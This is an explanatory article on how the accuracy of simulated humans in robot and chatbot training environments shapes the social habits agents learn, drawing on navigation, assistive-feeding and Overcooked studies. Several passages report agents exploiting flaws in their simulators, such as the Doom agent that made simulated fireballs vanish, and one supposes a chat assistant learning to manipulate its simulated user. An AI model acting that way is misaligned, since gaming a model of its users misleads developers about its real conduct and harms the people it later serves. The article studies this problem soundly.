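# How the fidelity of simulated humans shapes the social conduct learned by agents

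## What a simulated human does in a training environment

A simulated human, or human model, is a program that determines what a person does in the environment where developers train a robot or an AI assistant. It moves the pedestrians in a crowd simulator, controls the patient's head and limbs in a simulator for care robots, and writes the user's messages when a chatbot is trained. The robot or assistant learns from the consequences of its actions, and the human model produces the consequences that depend on a person. The fidelity of a human model is how closely its behavior matches that of the real people the trained system will meet.

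Agents learn social conduct, among other things. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behavior so that the experience of those around it is no worse, and perhaps better. The paper divides this into eight principles, including safety, comfort, politeness and legibility, which means that people can infer a robot's goal from how it moves. This definition fits machines that move around people. For agents that also provide care or hold conversations, social conduct covers a wider set of observable habits: yielding, keeping distance, waiting, asking, applying force gently and being truthful.

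### The person as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the method behind most of this training, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and gradually shifts toward the actions that score well. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation (often only part of it is visible), and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and faces a new state. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as an arrival, a collision or a time limit, after which the environment resets. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, so an agent can learn to accept a small loss now, such as by stopping for someone,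 if that avoids a larger loss later.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the environment's behavior using a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The chapter treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that rule, even a robot's own motors are part of the environment, and so is a person, because the robot can influence where the person walks next but cannot set it.

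For a robot near a person, it helps to split the state into the robot's part, x, and the person's part, h. As long as the two do not touch, the transition function separates, at least roughly, into two factors:

P(x′, h′ | x, h, a) = M(x′ | x, a) × H(h′ | h, x, a)

A robot's training environment combines mechanics, which determine where the wheels take the robot after a command, with a model of how humans behave. *KinematicRL* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the transition function of its crowd simulator as covering both the robot's motion and the evolution of the crowd. Many learning methods don't examine either part. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), on robots in dense crowds, treats the whole dynamics as a black box, so learning uses only the resulting states and rewards. Such methods therefore treat a programmer's guess about how pedestrians behave the same way as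 the geometry of a turning wheel.

### One step in a corridor, at a mouth and in a chat

In *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (Siebinga and Abbink, 2025), a robot starts at one end of a simulated sidewalk, 15 meters long and 2.5 meters wide, and a modeled walker starts at the other. The robot observes both parties' positions, velocities and headings, along with its own previous action, and chooses an acceleration and a steering command. The simulator moves the robot and then runs the human model. The walker has a plan for its own path and a probability distribution over where the robot will pass, which depends on the robot's lateral position and heading. Together, these determine the walker's perceived risk of collision, and the walker changes its plan only if that risk exceeds its personal threshold. The new positions make up the next state, and the robot receives a small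 reward for progress, small penalties for jerky control, a large penalty for a collision, and a large bonus for reaching the far end.

After 12,000 such episodes, the robot had learned to pick a side early, which works because this walker responds to position and heading. Siebinga and Abbink caution that nobody had yet validated the walker model on real pedestrians, so the habit may not carry over to them.

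A reward can penalize a robot for coming too close to a person, even without a collision. In the reward that Xu and colleagues use, the robot gains 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.25 for a collision and loses 0.01 for an ordinary step. Inside a walker's comfort distance, it loses half the shortfall in meters every second, so a robot that stays 20 centimeters too close for one second loses 0.1.

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) is a physics simulator for robots that help people eat, drink, wash and dress. In its feeding task, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. Ten times a second, the robot observes the position and orientation of the spoon and the patient's head, the angles of its seven arm joints, and the force at the spoon. It then makes a small change to each joint, and a physics engine computes the new positions of the arm, the spoon,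 the patient's head and the small spheres that represent food. In the simpler version, the patient tries to hold still. In the other, a second policy moves the patient's head and trains alongside the robot's policy on the same reward. The reward rises as the spoon nears the mouth and as food enters it. It falls when the arm moves fast, when food spills or enters the mouth at speed, and when the robot applies force to the body away from the mouth or more than 10 newtons near the mouth (roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar).

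In this step, a formula penalizes the robot for being rough. A patient who holds still does not flinch or push the spoon away, so the only consequences of a hard jab are that penalty and any physical effect on the food.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) starts each simulated chat from an intent, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. The user simulator receives the intent but the assistant does not. The assistant observes the transcript up to the user's latest message, and its action is an entire reply. The simulator then writes the user's next message or ends the conversation. Conversations have at most five exchanges, as do 91% of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats between people and language models. When the conversation ends, two other language models, which do see the intent, each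 grade the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average grade is the assistant's only reward.

A chat of this kind has no mechanics to compute, so H is the whole environment, and Suh and colleagues call the user its transition function. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text simulators, where they group programs that predict a user's reply with programs that predict the next web page or the output of a computer terminal. The user's hidden intent matters most for social conduct. An assistant that cannot see this intent can guess or ask, and how much training rewards asking depends on the simulator's reply.

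### Why developers simulate people

The most obvious reason to simulate the human is the number of trials that training requires. Erickson and colleagues ran 50,000 trials of 20 seconds for each policy. For the feeding task, this would mean feeding a live patient for about 278 hours without a break, much of that time with a robot arm that had not yet learned to feed anyone. They trained 24 policies, one for each pairing of four robots with six tasks, and repeated each training three times, for a total of about 20,000 hours of assistance. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation policy for 100 million steps of a tenth of a second, equivalent to about 116 days of walking among pedestrians. The simulated run took 26 hours on one graphics card.

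Safety is an equally important reason to simulate humans, because an agent learns partly by making mistakes. A robot that has to discover the consequences of a collision must first have one. Assistants pose a less visible risk while they learn, and Suh and colleagues list the risk of exposing people to undertrained models among the reasons for using simulators. Live studies are also expensive. Francis and colleagues describe large field studies as the most resource-intensive and complex kind, and potentially the most dangerous. They add that researchers usually test deliberately weakened versions of a method only in simulation, because testing them on people would waste the participants' time.

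Recordings of real people avoid some of this expense, but a recording shows only how the person responded to what actually happened. If an agent acts differently, something else has to supply the person's response.

Developers can also read a simulated person's internal state. Siebinga and Abbink trained a second robot with a small penalty on the simulated walker's perceived risk, which real passers-by do not report. The robot learned to angle away from the walker at the distance where this lowered the perceived risk most. How useful such a penalty is depends on whether the simulated value matches anything real pedestrians think or feel.

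### Four meanings of fidelity

Researchers divide the fidelity of simulated chat users in several ways. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) separates what users do in a conversation, the emotions and knowledge they bring to it, and the surface form of their messages. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) lists realism alongside controllability and the ability to expose a customer-service agent's weaknesses. Neither scheme transfers easily to simulated walkers and patients. Four aspects of fidelity do transfer, and a human model can do well on any one of them and badly on the rest: the simulated person's body or surface, behavior when the agent plays no part, reactions to the agent, and differences between one person and the next.

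A simulated human's body and appearance determine what the agent perceives. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) note that most mobile robots with a flat laser scanner carry it 10 to 20 centimeters above the floor, where it detects a person as two shins. Most simulators show the robot a disc instead. The beam also passes over the shoe, which extends 20 to 30 centimeters in front of the ankle, so a robot can run over a person's toes without detecting them. Vaglio and colleagues gave their simulated walkers two feet that step alternately, each staying planted until its next swing. The feet change what the scanner registers and what counts as a collision, but the walkers' routes still come from a variant of the social force model, in which goals attract people while walls and other people repel them. Comparable questions for other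 simulated humans are whether a patient's arm can bend into a pose that no real arm could reach, and whether a chat user's messages have the length and spelling mistakes of real ones.

Behavior without the agent is what people would do anyway, such as how fast they walk, where they cross, and what they first type into a chat window. Wang and colleagues extracted pedestrians' paths from 33.8 hours of walking-tour videos and replayed them around the robot, which preserves real speeds and crossings, apart from tracking errors. The walkers follow their recorded paths even if the robot is standing on them, so H in the formula above no longer depends on x or a. One of the simulators that Suh and colleagues compare similarly starts with a real user's opening message and has a language model write the rest.

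Reactivity is the dependence of H on what the agent does. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) distinguishes open-loop models, which generate a person's actions independently of the robot's, from interactive ones, which adapt to the robot. The sidewalk walker is interactive. A simulated human can also have a detailed body without reacting to the agent. The pedestrians in *SocialNav* (2025) have animated skeletons that walk and run, but they keep to their own routes and do not cooperate with the robot.

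Developers often deliberately make simulated pedestrians unresponsive to the robot. Vaglio and colleagues train in what they call ghost mode, in which pedestrians do not notice the robot, so that the policy learns to dodge people and cannot rely on them to step aside. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) does the same to make the robot fully responsible for avoiding people. Both make the robot visible again for testing, so the policy does not encounter pedestrians who respond to it until after training.

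How much simulated people differ from one another can only be judged across a whole population. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) treats fidelity as how well a model reproduces the distribution of responses in the population it stands for, and cites earlier work in which simulated people drifted toward a flattering "average person." A single case may not reveal this kind of error, because it is believable that one user would approve broken work but not that every user would. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared a population with that flaw to an unaltered one. With ten sessions from each, a comparison of how often users performed each kind of act ranked the unaltered population higher in 85% of draws.

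A simulated population can match human averages without matching how people vary. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) checks, among other things, whether traits correlate in simulated people as they do in real ones, and whether the simulated people make the same kinds of mistakes. On puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, for example, simulated people could err as often as real people but give different wrong answers.

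Random variation also differs from realistic variation. Xu and colleagues draw each walker's preferred speed from a range of 0.5 to 1.5 meters per second, so the robot practices with slow and fast walkers whether or not real crowds have that mix. In the default set-up of Erickson and colleagues, each patient randomly receives a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion, but has one of only two bodies, male or female, both with median measurements. The robot therefore practices with many degrees of tremor but never with a very large or very small patient.

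## How an error in the human model becomes a habit of the agent

A robot and a person reach a narrow doorway at the same moment. The robot loses 3 points of reward if it waits. If it pushes through, it loses nothing when the person yields but 20 points when the person keeps coming. If people yield with probability p, a robot that pushes through loses 20 × (1 − p) points on average, which is less than 3 only if p is above 0.85.

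Suppose the simulated people yield 95% of the time. Pushing then costs an average of 1 point per doorway and waiting costs 3, so the robot learns to push. Pushing is its best response to these people, meaning the policy that earns the most reward against a given partner. If real people yield only 60% of the time, pushing costs an average of 8 points, while waiting still costs 3. The trained policy does not record the 95% yield rate that justified pushing, so the robot keeps pushing unless someone retrains it.

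Many errors do no harm. If real people yield 88% of the time, they refuse more than twice as often as the simulated people do, but pushing loses 2.4 points and is still the better choice. Other errors change the habit but do little harm. A robot trained among people who yield 84% of the time will wait, and if real people yield 86% of the time, it loses 0.2 points per doorway by waiting. A wrong habit loses 20 times the distance between the real rate and the threshold of 0.85. The model's error matters only if it puts the simulated rate on the opposite side of that threshold from the real rate, and the size of the error doesn't affect the loss.

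If the simulated people never yield, the robot loses 20 points every time it pushes, so it learns always to wait. When real people yield 60% of the time, this model is off by 60 percentage points and the first model by only 35, yet the robot trained with this one learns the right habit. Among people who yield 95% of the time, the same robot would lose 2 points at every doorway. A robot trained among simulated pedestrians who do not notice it also errs toward caution.

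An average yielding rate can hide differences between people that a robot could use. A rate of 60% may mean that everyone yields at 60% of doorways, or that 60% of people always yield and the rest never do. In the second case, if the robot can tell the two groups apart by how they walk, it can push past those who yield and wait for those who don't, losing an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. It will learn to do this only if simulated people differ in the same way and their walk shows which group they belong to.

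### How far an error can reach

Most tasks have many steps, and a person's reaction at one step affects all the later ones. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far such errors can add up. It takes one fixed policy and compares its value in the model with its value in reality. Value here means the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The reward at each step lies between 0 and R. The transition error ε is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next state, in whichever situation that share is largest. Mathematicians call this share the total variation distance, and in the doorway it is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The two values then differ by at most

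γεR / (1 − γ)²

The formula is the product of three limits. At each step, the model misplaces at most ε of the probability. This error can change all the reward from the next step on, which totals at most γR/(1 − γ). Discounting limits the effective number of steps to about 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and R = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.0001 = 495. A policy can earn a total reward of at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is almost five times the largest possible difference.

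Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this looseness to the usual proof. The proof adds a fresh 5% of misplaced probability at every step, so after 20 steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it goes on adding. They instead followed the share on which model and reality still agree, which shrinks by at most 5% per step and never falls below zero. This gives a bound of

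R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

or about 83 out of 100 in the same example. No smaller bound can hold in general, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In reality, the system stays forever in a state that pays 1 point per step. In the model, it has a 5% chance at every step of dropping into a state that pays nothing, from which it never returns. A conversational equivalent would be a simulated user who has a 5% chance of giving up for good after each message, standing in for a real user who never gives up.

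A bound of 83 out of 100 gives a developer almost no guarantee about a long task, but it is more useful for showing how errors grow with the length of an interaction. With γ = 0.9, the maximum total is 10, and the same 5% error can shift the value by only about 3. A human model that is accurate enough for a brief encounter may therefore be far too inaccurate for an hour of care.

The bound covers the worst case over all policies and situations, so it cannot show whether a particular habit is right. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version that averages the error over the situations a policy reaches in the model, so a mistake about people the robot never meets there does not add to the error. Total variation also treats small errors harshly when people move through continuous space. If a model predicts with certainty that a walker will stop one centimeter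 from where the real walker always stops, its error is 100%, the same as if it had predicted a collision. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prefer the Wasserstein distance for continuous states because it accounts for how far apart the predicted and actual outcomes are.

The lemma concerns a fixed policy, but developers want to know how much they lose by training in the wrong model. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most the sum of the model's error about the truly best policy and its error about the policy that training selects. In the doorway example, the model is right about waiting, which loses 3 points either way, but wrong by 7 points about pushing. The loss from training in the model is therefore at most 7 points, and is actually 5. For a long task, the worst case is twice the bound for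 a fixed policy, or 166 points in the example above, which is again more than any possible loss.

### Why training finds the errors

Even if a human model's errors average out to zero, the habit that scores highest in simulation will, on average, be overrated. Suppose a robot could adopt any of ten habits, all equally good with real people, and the simulator scores each one point too high or too low at random. The chance that it overrates at least one habit is 1,023 in 1,024, and training then selects an overrated habit. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimization bias. They studied physics simulators in which quantities such as mass and friction vary randomly between runs. They showed that a policy's score in a finite sample of these simulators overestimates its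 true performance even when the errors are unbiased, and that the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

Developers usually fit a model to recordings of earlier behavior and measure its accuracy on similar recordings. But as training changes the agent's policy, the agent reaches situations that the recordings hardly cover. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which an agent can learn to visit repeatedly. They argue for judging a simulator by the largest gap, across all policies, between the reward a policy gets in the simulator and the reward it gets in reality. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not distinguish reward that comes from a true regularity from reward that comes from a defect in the simulator, since both raise the score.

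Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, measured how much worse an agent can do in a real game than in the simulation it was trained in. They trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom, using recordings of random play. In this scene, monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They then trained an agent entirely inside the network's imitation of the game. In the version with the least randomness, the agent survived for 2,086 steps on average. In the real game, the same agent survived for 193, about the same as the 210 steps of a player moving at random. In early experiments, an agent found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some games and made fireballs disappear as they formed, but these movements don't affect the monsters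 in the real game.

Adding randomness to the imitation helped the agent in the real game, up to a point. At a middle setting, it survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game, but at the highest setting it survived for only 753 in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". A chat assistant that learned to manipulate its simulated user would be exploiting a model in much the same way.

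A mathematical result suggests that better modeling will not remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality, as the simulated doorway ranks pushing above waiting. The paper proves that, when an agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies are equally good in either the model or reality. The central step of the proof considers small changes to a policy. If such a change improves the policy's value in the model but worsens it in reality, the policies before and after the change form a misranked pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the model must rank all policies correctly.

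The theorem proves that misranked pairs exist, but not that training will end up at a harmful one. Many reversals may be as trivial as the difference between 84% and 86% in the doorway. The paper therefore also calculates a safe horizon, the longest task for which no reversal can exceed a chosen size in both the model and reality. With a 5% transition error and rewards between 0 and 1, one policy cannot beat another by more than 1 point in the model and lose to it by more than 1 point in reality as long as the task has an effective length of at most about 5.5 steps. Cutting the error to 1% only doubles this limit, to 11 steps.

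*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* draws a parallel with the Lucas critique, a 1976 argument in economics that policy rules based on an estimated model can fail because people adapt to the rules. People also adapt to robots, so a perfectly accurate recording of how people walk past each other may still be a poor guide to how they will walk past a robot that has learned to push.

### The Overcooked experiments

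Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how an agent's training partner affects its work with people. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then dish up the soup and deliver it, for which both receive 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another neither cook can reach everything needed to make a soup.

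Carroll and colleagues chose a cooperative game because a wrong assumption about the other player does more harm there than in a competitive game. In their example payoff tables, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent may expect 3 points and receive 7 when the opponent blunders, while an agent that counts on a perfect teammate may aim for 8 points and receive 1 because the teammate does not do their part.

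They compared agents that had met only other programs with an agent that had practiced with a model of human players:

- The self-play agent trained with copies of itself.
- The population agent trained in a group of three, in which an altered copy of a better performer regularly replaced the worst one.
- The human-aware agent trained with a model made by behavior cloning, that is, by training a network to copy recorded human actions.

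The recordings covered only 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each played by two people recruited online. Carroll and colleagues had dropped pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, so the clone imitated only reasonably competent players. It also tended to get stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into its partner, so they added a rule that made it move at random after three steps in the same place. In three kitchens, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person when paired with themselves. They did much worse in the other two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

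The human-aware agent treated the clone as part of its environment, just like the pots and counters. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to play well. The clone kept working whatever they did, so they fell into the habit of letting it earn the points alone. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

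For the first test, the researchers made a second clone from the half of the recordings they had held back, and used it as a proxy for the human partner. The self-play and population agents scored very well with their own kind but far worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match even the first clone's score. The human-aware agent did considerably better. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy to show how well an agent could do with a perfect model of its partner. The human-aware agent scored lower than that agent, and they attribute the shortfall to the differences between the two clones. Few experiments measure the effect of an imperfect human model so directly.

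A planner, which searches ahead for the best sequence of actions instead of learning by trial, was more sensitive to such errors. It did well when its model of the partner was the proxy itself, but when the model was the first clone, it often got stuck in loops with the proxy for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. The set-up was partly at fault, because the planner needed partners that never act at random, and a random move would have broken many of these loops. Even so, the clone was too inaccurate for a planner that relied on it completely, although it was built from the same kind of data and by the same method as the proxy.

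### Why the effect was weaker with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played all five kitchens with one of the three learning agents. The human-aware agent earned more than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant against both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01), though smaller than when the agents played with the proxy. The results with people and with the proxy are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers later improved the training settings and reran only the simulated part.

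The advantage over self-play also depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person barely tried to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. With the uncooperative players included, the advantage was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). There are good reasons to exclude people who are not playing the game, but people also test and obstruct robots in public places, and a clone of cooperative players never behaves this way.

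Carroll and colleagues suggest two reasons for the smaller effect. First, the clone was a very poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so training with it gave the agent wrong expectations there. Second, people adapt to the agent, unlike the proxy. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play and population agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when a person stood in the way. Real players worked this out and kept clear. In the ring-shaped Coordination Ring kitchen, these agents usually expected traffic in only one direction and kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until the person gave up. The human-aware agent was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. The researchers present these observations as speculation because they did not count such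 events.

If the explanation is right, a team's score understates how badly an agent behaves. When a person learns to step out of the agent's way, the team still makes the delivery and earns the reward. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a later Overcooked study in which people took on a growing share of the deliveries over repeated games with an AI partner, with no observable change in the team's performance. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested agents with 40 people, also counted collisions per delivery, a more direct measure of how well two cooks work together.

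The human-aware agent also got no experience in training of a partner who learns, because its clone never adapted to it. In the doorway example, the equivalent flaw is a simulated yielding rate fixed at 60%, when real people yield more often once they know that the robot pushes. Among such people, the robot's training might appear to have been correct from the start.

### What Overcooked measures

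Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it encounters more varied situations. The benefit might come from that variety rather than from the clone's resemblance to a person. They thought this unlikely because the population agent should also have met more variety yet did no better, but they did not rule it out.

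In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that variety matters. For each kitchen, they trained ten self-play agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training, then paired each agent with the others. They then repeated the experiment, but started each training game from a situation that had come up when two different agents played together. The agents still practiced only with copies of themselves, so no two different agents could develop shared customs. The table gives average rewards with a copy and with an unfamiliar partner.

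| Kitchen | Usual start: copy | Usual start: unfamiliar partner | Varied start: copy | Varied start: unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, there was almost no difference to explain. In the other three, varied starts raised the scores with unfamiliar partners by between 55 and 102 points. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail in Overcooked mostly because they meet unfamiliar situations, and only slightly because they struggle to coordinate with someone else. They also tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the human-aware one. When a person put plates on several counters, these agents stood in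 corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, although they could still perform every step needed to make soup.

This weakens the 2019 experiment as evidence that the clone helped because it resembled people, but does not refute that explanation. Gessler and colleagues paired programs only with other programs, and two programs trained by the same method probably differ less from each other than a program does from a person. The varied starts also came from games between unfamiliar partners, so they carried some information about how other cooks play. Even with these starts, a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit.

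A robot may fail because it has never seen someone stop in a doorway, or because it has seen this often and misjudges what the person will do next. Training with varied partners addresses the first problem, but only partly the second. Suppose simulated people's yielding rates range evenly from 0 to 100%. If the robot cannot tell who will yield, only the average rate of 50% affects what it learns, and it waits. The developer's choice of range then determines the robot's habit, just as the choice of a single rate did before.

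Gessler and colleagues then designed a new version of the game in which variety alone is not enough. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and in many of the new layouts only one of them can see which recipe to cook. Self-play agents invented private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that meant nothing to unfamiliar partners. In one simple layout, where wrong deliveries lose points, agents scored 154 with a copy of themselves and −55 with an unfamiliar partner. Varied starts raised the score with an unfamiliar partner only to −17, although they helped much more in a layout where a cook could reveal the recipe by starting to make it. A cook who cannot see the recipe is in a similar position to an assistant that cannot see its user's intent, because both must interpret their partner's actions. A clone of human players could supply some of the signals that people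 use, but Gessler and colleagues did not train or test with one.

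## The rules and recordings that move simulated pedestrians

Most simulated pedestrians follow rules that researchers wrote by hand, whereas the Overcooked clone imitated recorded people. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier platforms for testing robots among pedestrians. Five, including both from 2025, use the social force model, ORCA or a choice of the two. Of the other two, one replays recorded paths and one uses a different formula. Neither the social force model nor ORCA distinguishes a robot from a person, so whoever builds the simulator must decide whether the simulated pedestrians treat the robot as another pedestrian, treat it as an obstacle or ignore it.

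### Social forces

Helbing and Molnár published the social force model in 1995, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, partly as a tool for planning walkways and stations. Its inputs are the positions and velocities of the people nearby, the position of the walls, and the walker's next waypoint. Its output is the walker's acceleration. The forces are not physical pushes. They stand for a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. In slightly simplified form, the equation of motion is

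dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(walls) + random fluctuation

Here v is the walker's velocity, v₀ the preferred speed, e the direction of the next waypoint, and τ the time the walker takes to correct a wrong velocity. In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, preferred speeds average 1.34 meters per second and τ is half a second, so a typical walker starting from rest accelerates at 1.34/0.5 = 2.68 meters per second squared.

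Each nearby person adds a repulsion that points away from that person and fades exponentially:

f = (V₀/σ) × exp(−b/σ)

With V₀ = 2.1 and σ = 0.3, the repulsion from another person is 7 × exp(−b/0.3) meters per second squared. If the other person stands still, b is the distance in meters, so the repulsion is 1.3 at half a meter and only 0.25 at one meter. If the other person is walking, the repulsion spreads along an ellipse that reaches from where that person is now to where they will be in two seconds, so walkers also keep out of the space ahead of others. People outside a 200-degree field of view repel half as strongly. Walls repel in a similar way.

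The rule works less well for some single encounters than for crowds. When a walker heads exactly toward someone who is standing still, the repulsion points straight back, so the walker slows down and stops where the repulsion equals the pull of the goal, about 29 centimeters from the other person's center. Two real bodies would overlap at that distance. Only the random fluctuation can move the walker to one side, and Helbing and Molnár left it out of their own simulations. Their evidence for the model came from crowds. Simulated walkers going the same way formed lanes, and two groups meeting at a narrow door took turns going through, as real crowds do.

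The model contains people and walls but no robot. *HuNavSim* (Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built on social forces, offers two simple ways to add one. A "regular" pedestrian treats the robot as another person, and an "impassive" one treats it as an obstacle. Vaglio and colleagues train their robot in the ghost mode, which leaves the robot out of the sum of forces.

### Giving the walker a front

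In the original model, a pedestrian is a point that moves equally easily in any direction. Told to go back and forth between two places, it slides forward and backward along a straight line. Real people mostly walk the way they face, and Farina, Fontanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Walking Ahead*, added this to the model. Their headed social force model first computes the usual forces and then uses them in three ways:

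- The part of the total force that points along the walker's heading speeds the walker up or slows them down.
- Only the repulsion from people and walls can push the walker sideways, and a damping term stops any sideways drift within a fraction of a second.
- The pull of the goal turns the body, and a stronger pull turns it faster.

With headings, a walker going back and forth makes a small U-turn at each end. Farina and colleagues also sent 20 simulated people through a two-meter door. People passed through at nearly the same rate in both models, 2.70 per second with headings and 2.75 without, but a measure of jerkiness was about 13 times higher in the original model, which lacks headings. In that model, people near the door vibrated, changed direction suddenly and bounced off each other. A planner could use either model to estimate how fast a hall empties, but a robot near the door has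 to predict individual movements, and it would get very different practice from the two models.

The headings did not fix every problem. When 50 simulated passengers tried to get off a train while 50 others got on through the same door, both models jammed until Farina and colleagues added a force that lets people slide past each other.

Modelers also choose the strength and reach of the repulsion. Farina and colleagues took theirs from an earlier version of the model, in which the force is 2,000 newtons when two bodies touch and falls by almost two-thirds with every 8 centimeters of gap. This gives a 75-kilogram walker an acceleration of 2.2 meters per second squared at a gap of 20 centimeters, but only 0.05 at half a meter. With these settings, a robot treated as a pedestrian can pass half a meter from someone's side with hardly any effect on that person's path. Farina and colleagues compared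 their model with the original only in simulation and left tests against real walkers for later. Simulators have nevertheless adopted it. For example, *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* uses it to move five people around three obstacles.

### ORCA and the shared dodge

Jur van den Berg and colleagues designed optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, for any number of moving bodies that all follow the same rule. It takes each body's position, velocity, radius and preferred velocity, and outputs a new velocity. Social forces push harder as people get closer, whereas ORCA calculates which velocities would lead to contact within a set time.

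The calculation goes pair by pair. For walkers A and B, ORCA finds all the relative velocities that would make them touch within that time. If their current relative velocity is one of these, the vector u is the smallest change that would avoid the collision. A takes half of it, which limits A's new velocity v to those that satisfy

(v − (v_A + ½u)) · n ≥ 0

Here v_A is A's current velocity and n is a vector of length one in the direction of u. The permitted velocities fill a half-plane, which is everything on one side of a straight line. B gets a matching half-plane on the opposite side. In a crowd, A has one half-plane for each neighbor. It chooses the velocity closest to its preferred one from those that lie in all the half-planes and do not exceed its top speed.

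Suppose a robot and a person, each 60 centimeters wide, approach each other head-on at 1 meter per second, with 3 meters between their centers. The smallest change in their relative velocity that avoids a collision is their closing speed times the sum of their radii divided by the distance, or 2 × 0.6/3 = 0.4 meters per second, nearly all of it sideways. Each makes half of that change, 0.2 meters per second, and they just miss each other.

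If the robot follows ORCA and the person makes no change, the velocity change needed to avoid a collision falls 0.2 meters per second short until the next update. The robot then recalculates from the current velocities and again makes half of the remaining change, so the shortfall shrinks to about 0.1, then 0.05, and so on. With ten updates a second, the robot makes nearly the whole change within half a second, before the two would have collided at 1.2 seconds. With slower updates or less space, it might not change its velocity in time.

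In a training environment, the roles are usually reversed. The simulated person follows ORCA, and the robot follows whatever policy it has learned so far. If the robot drives straight on, the person immediately makes half the change needed to avoid a collision, and nearly all the rest within half a second. The equal split therefore describes the person's behavior only in the first step. As long as there is space, the person soon makes up for whatever the robot doesn't do, which gives a robot in training little reason to make its own share of the change.

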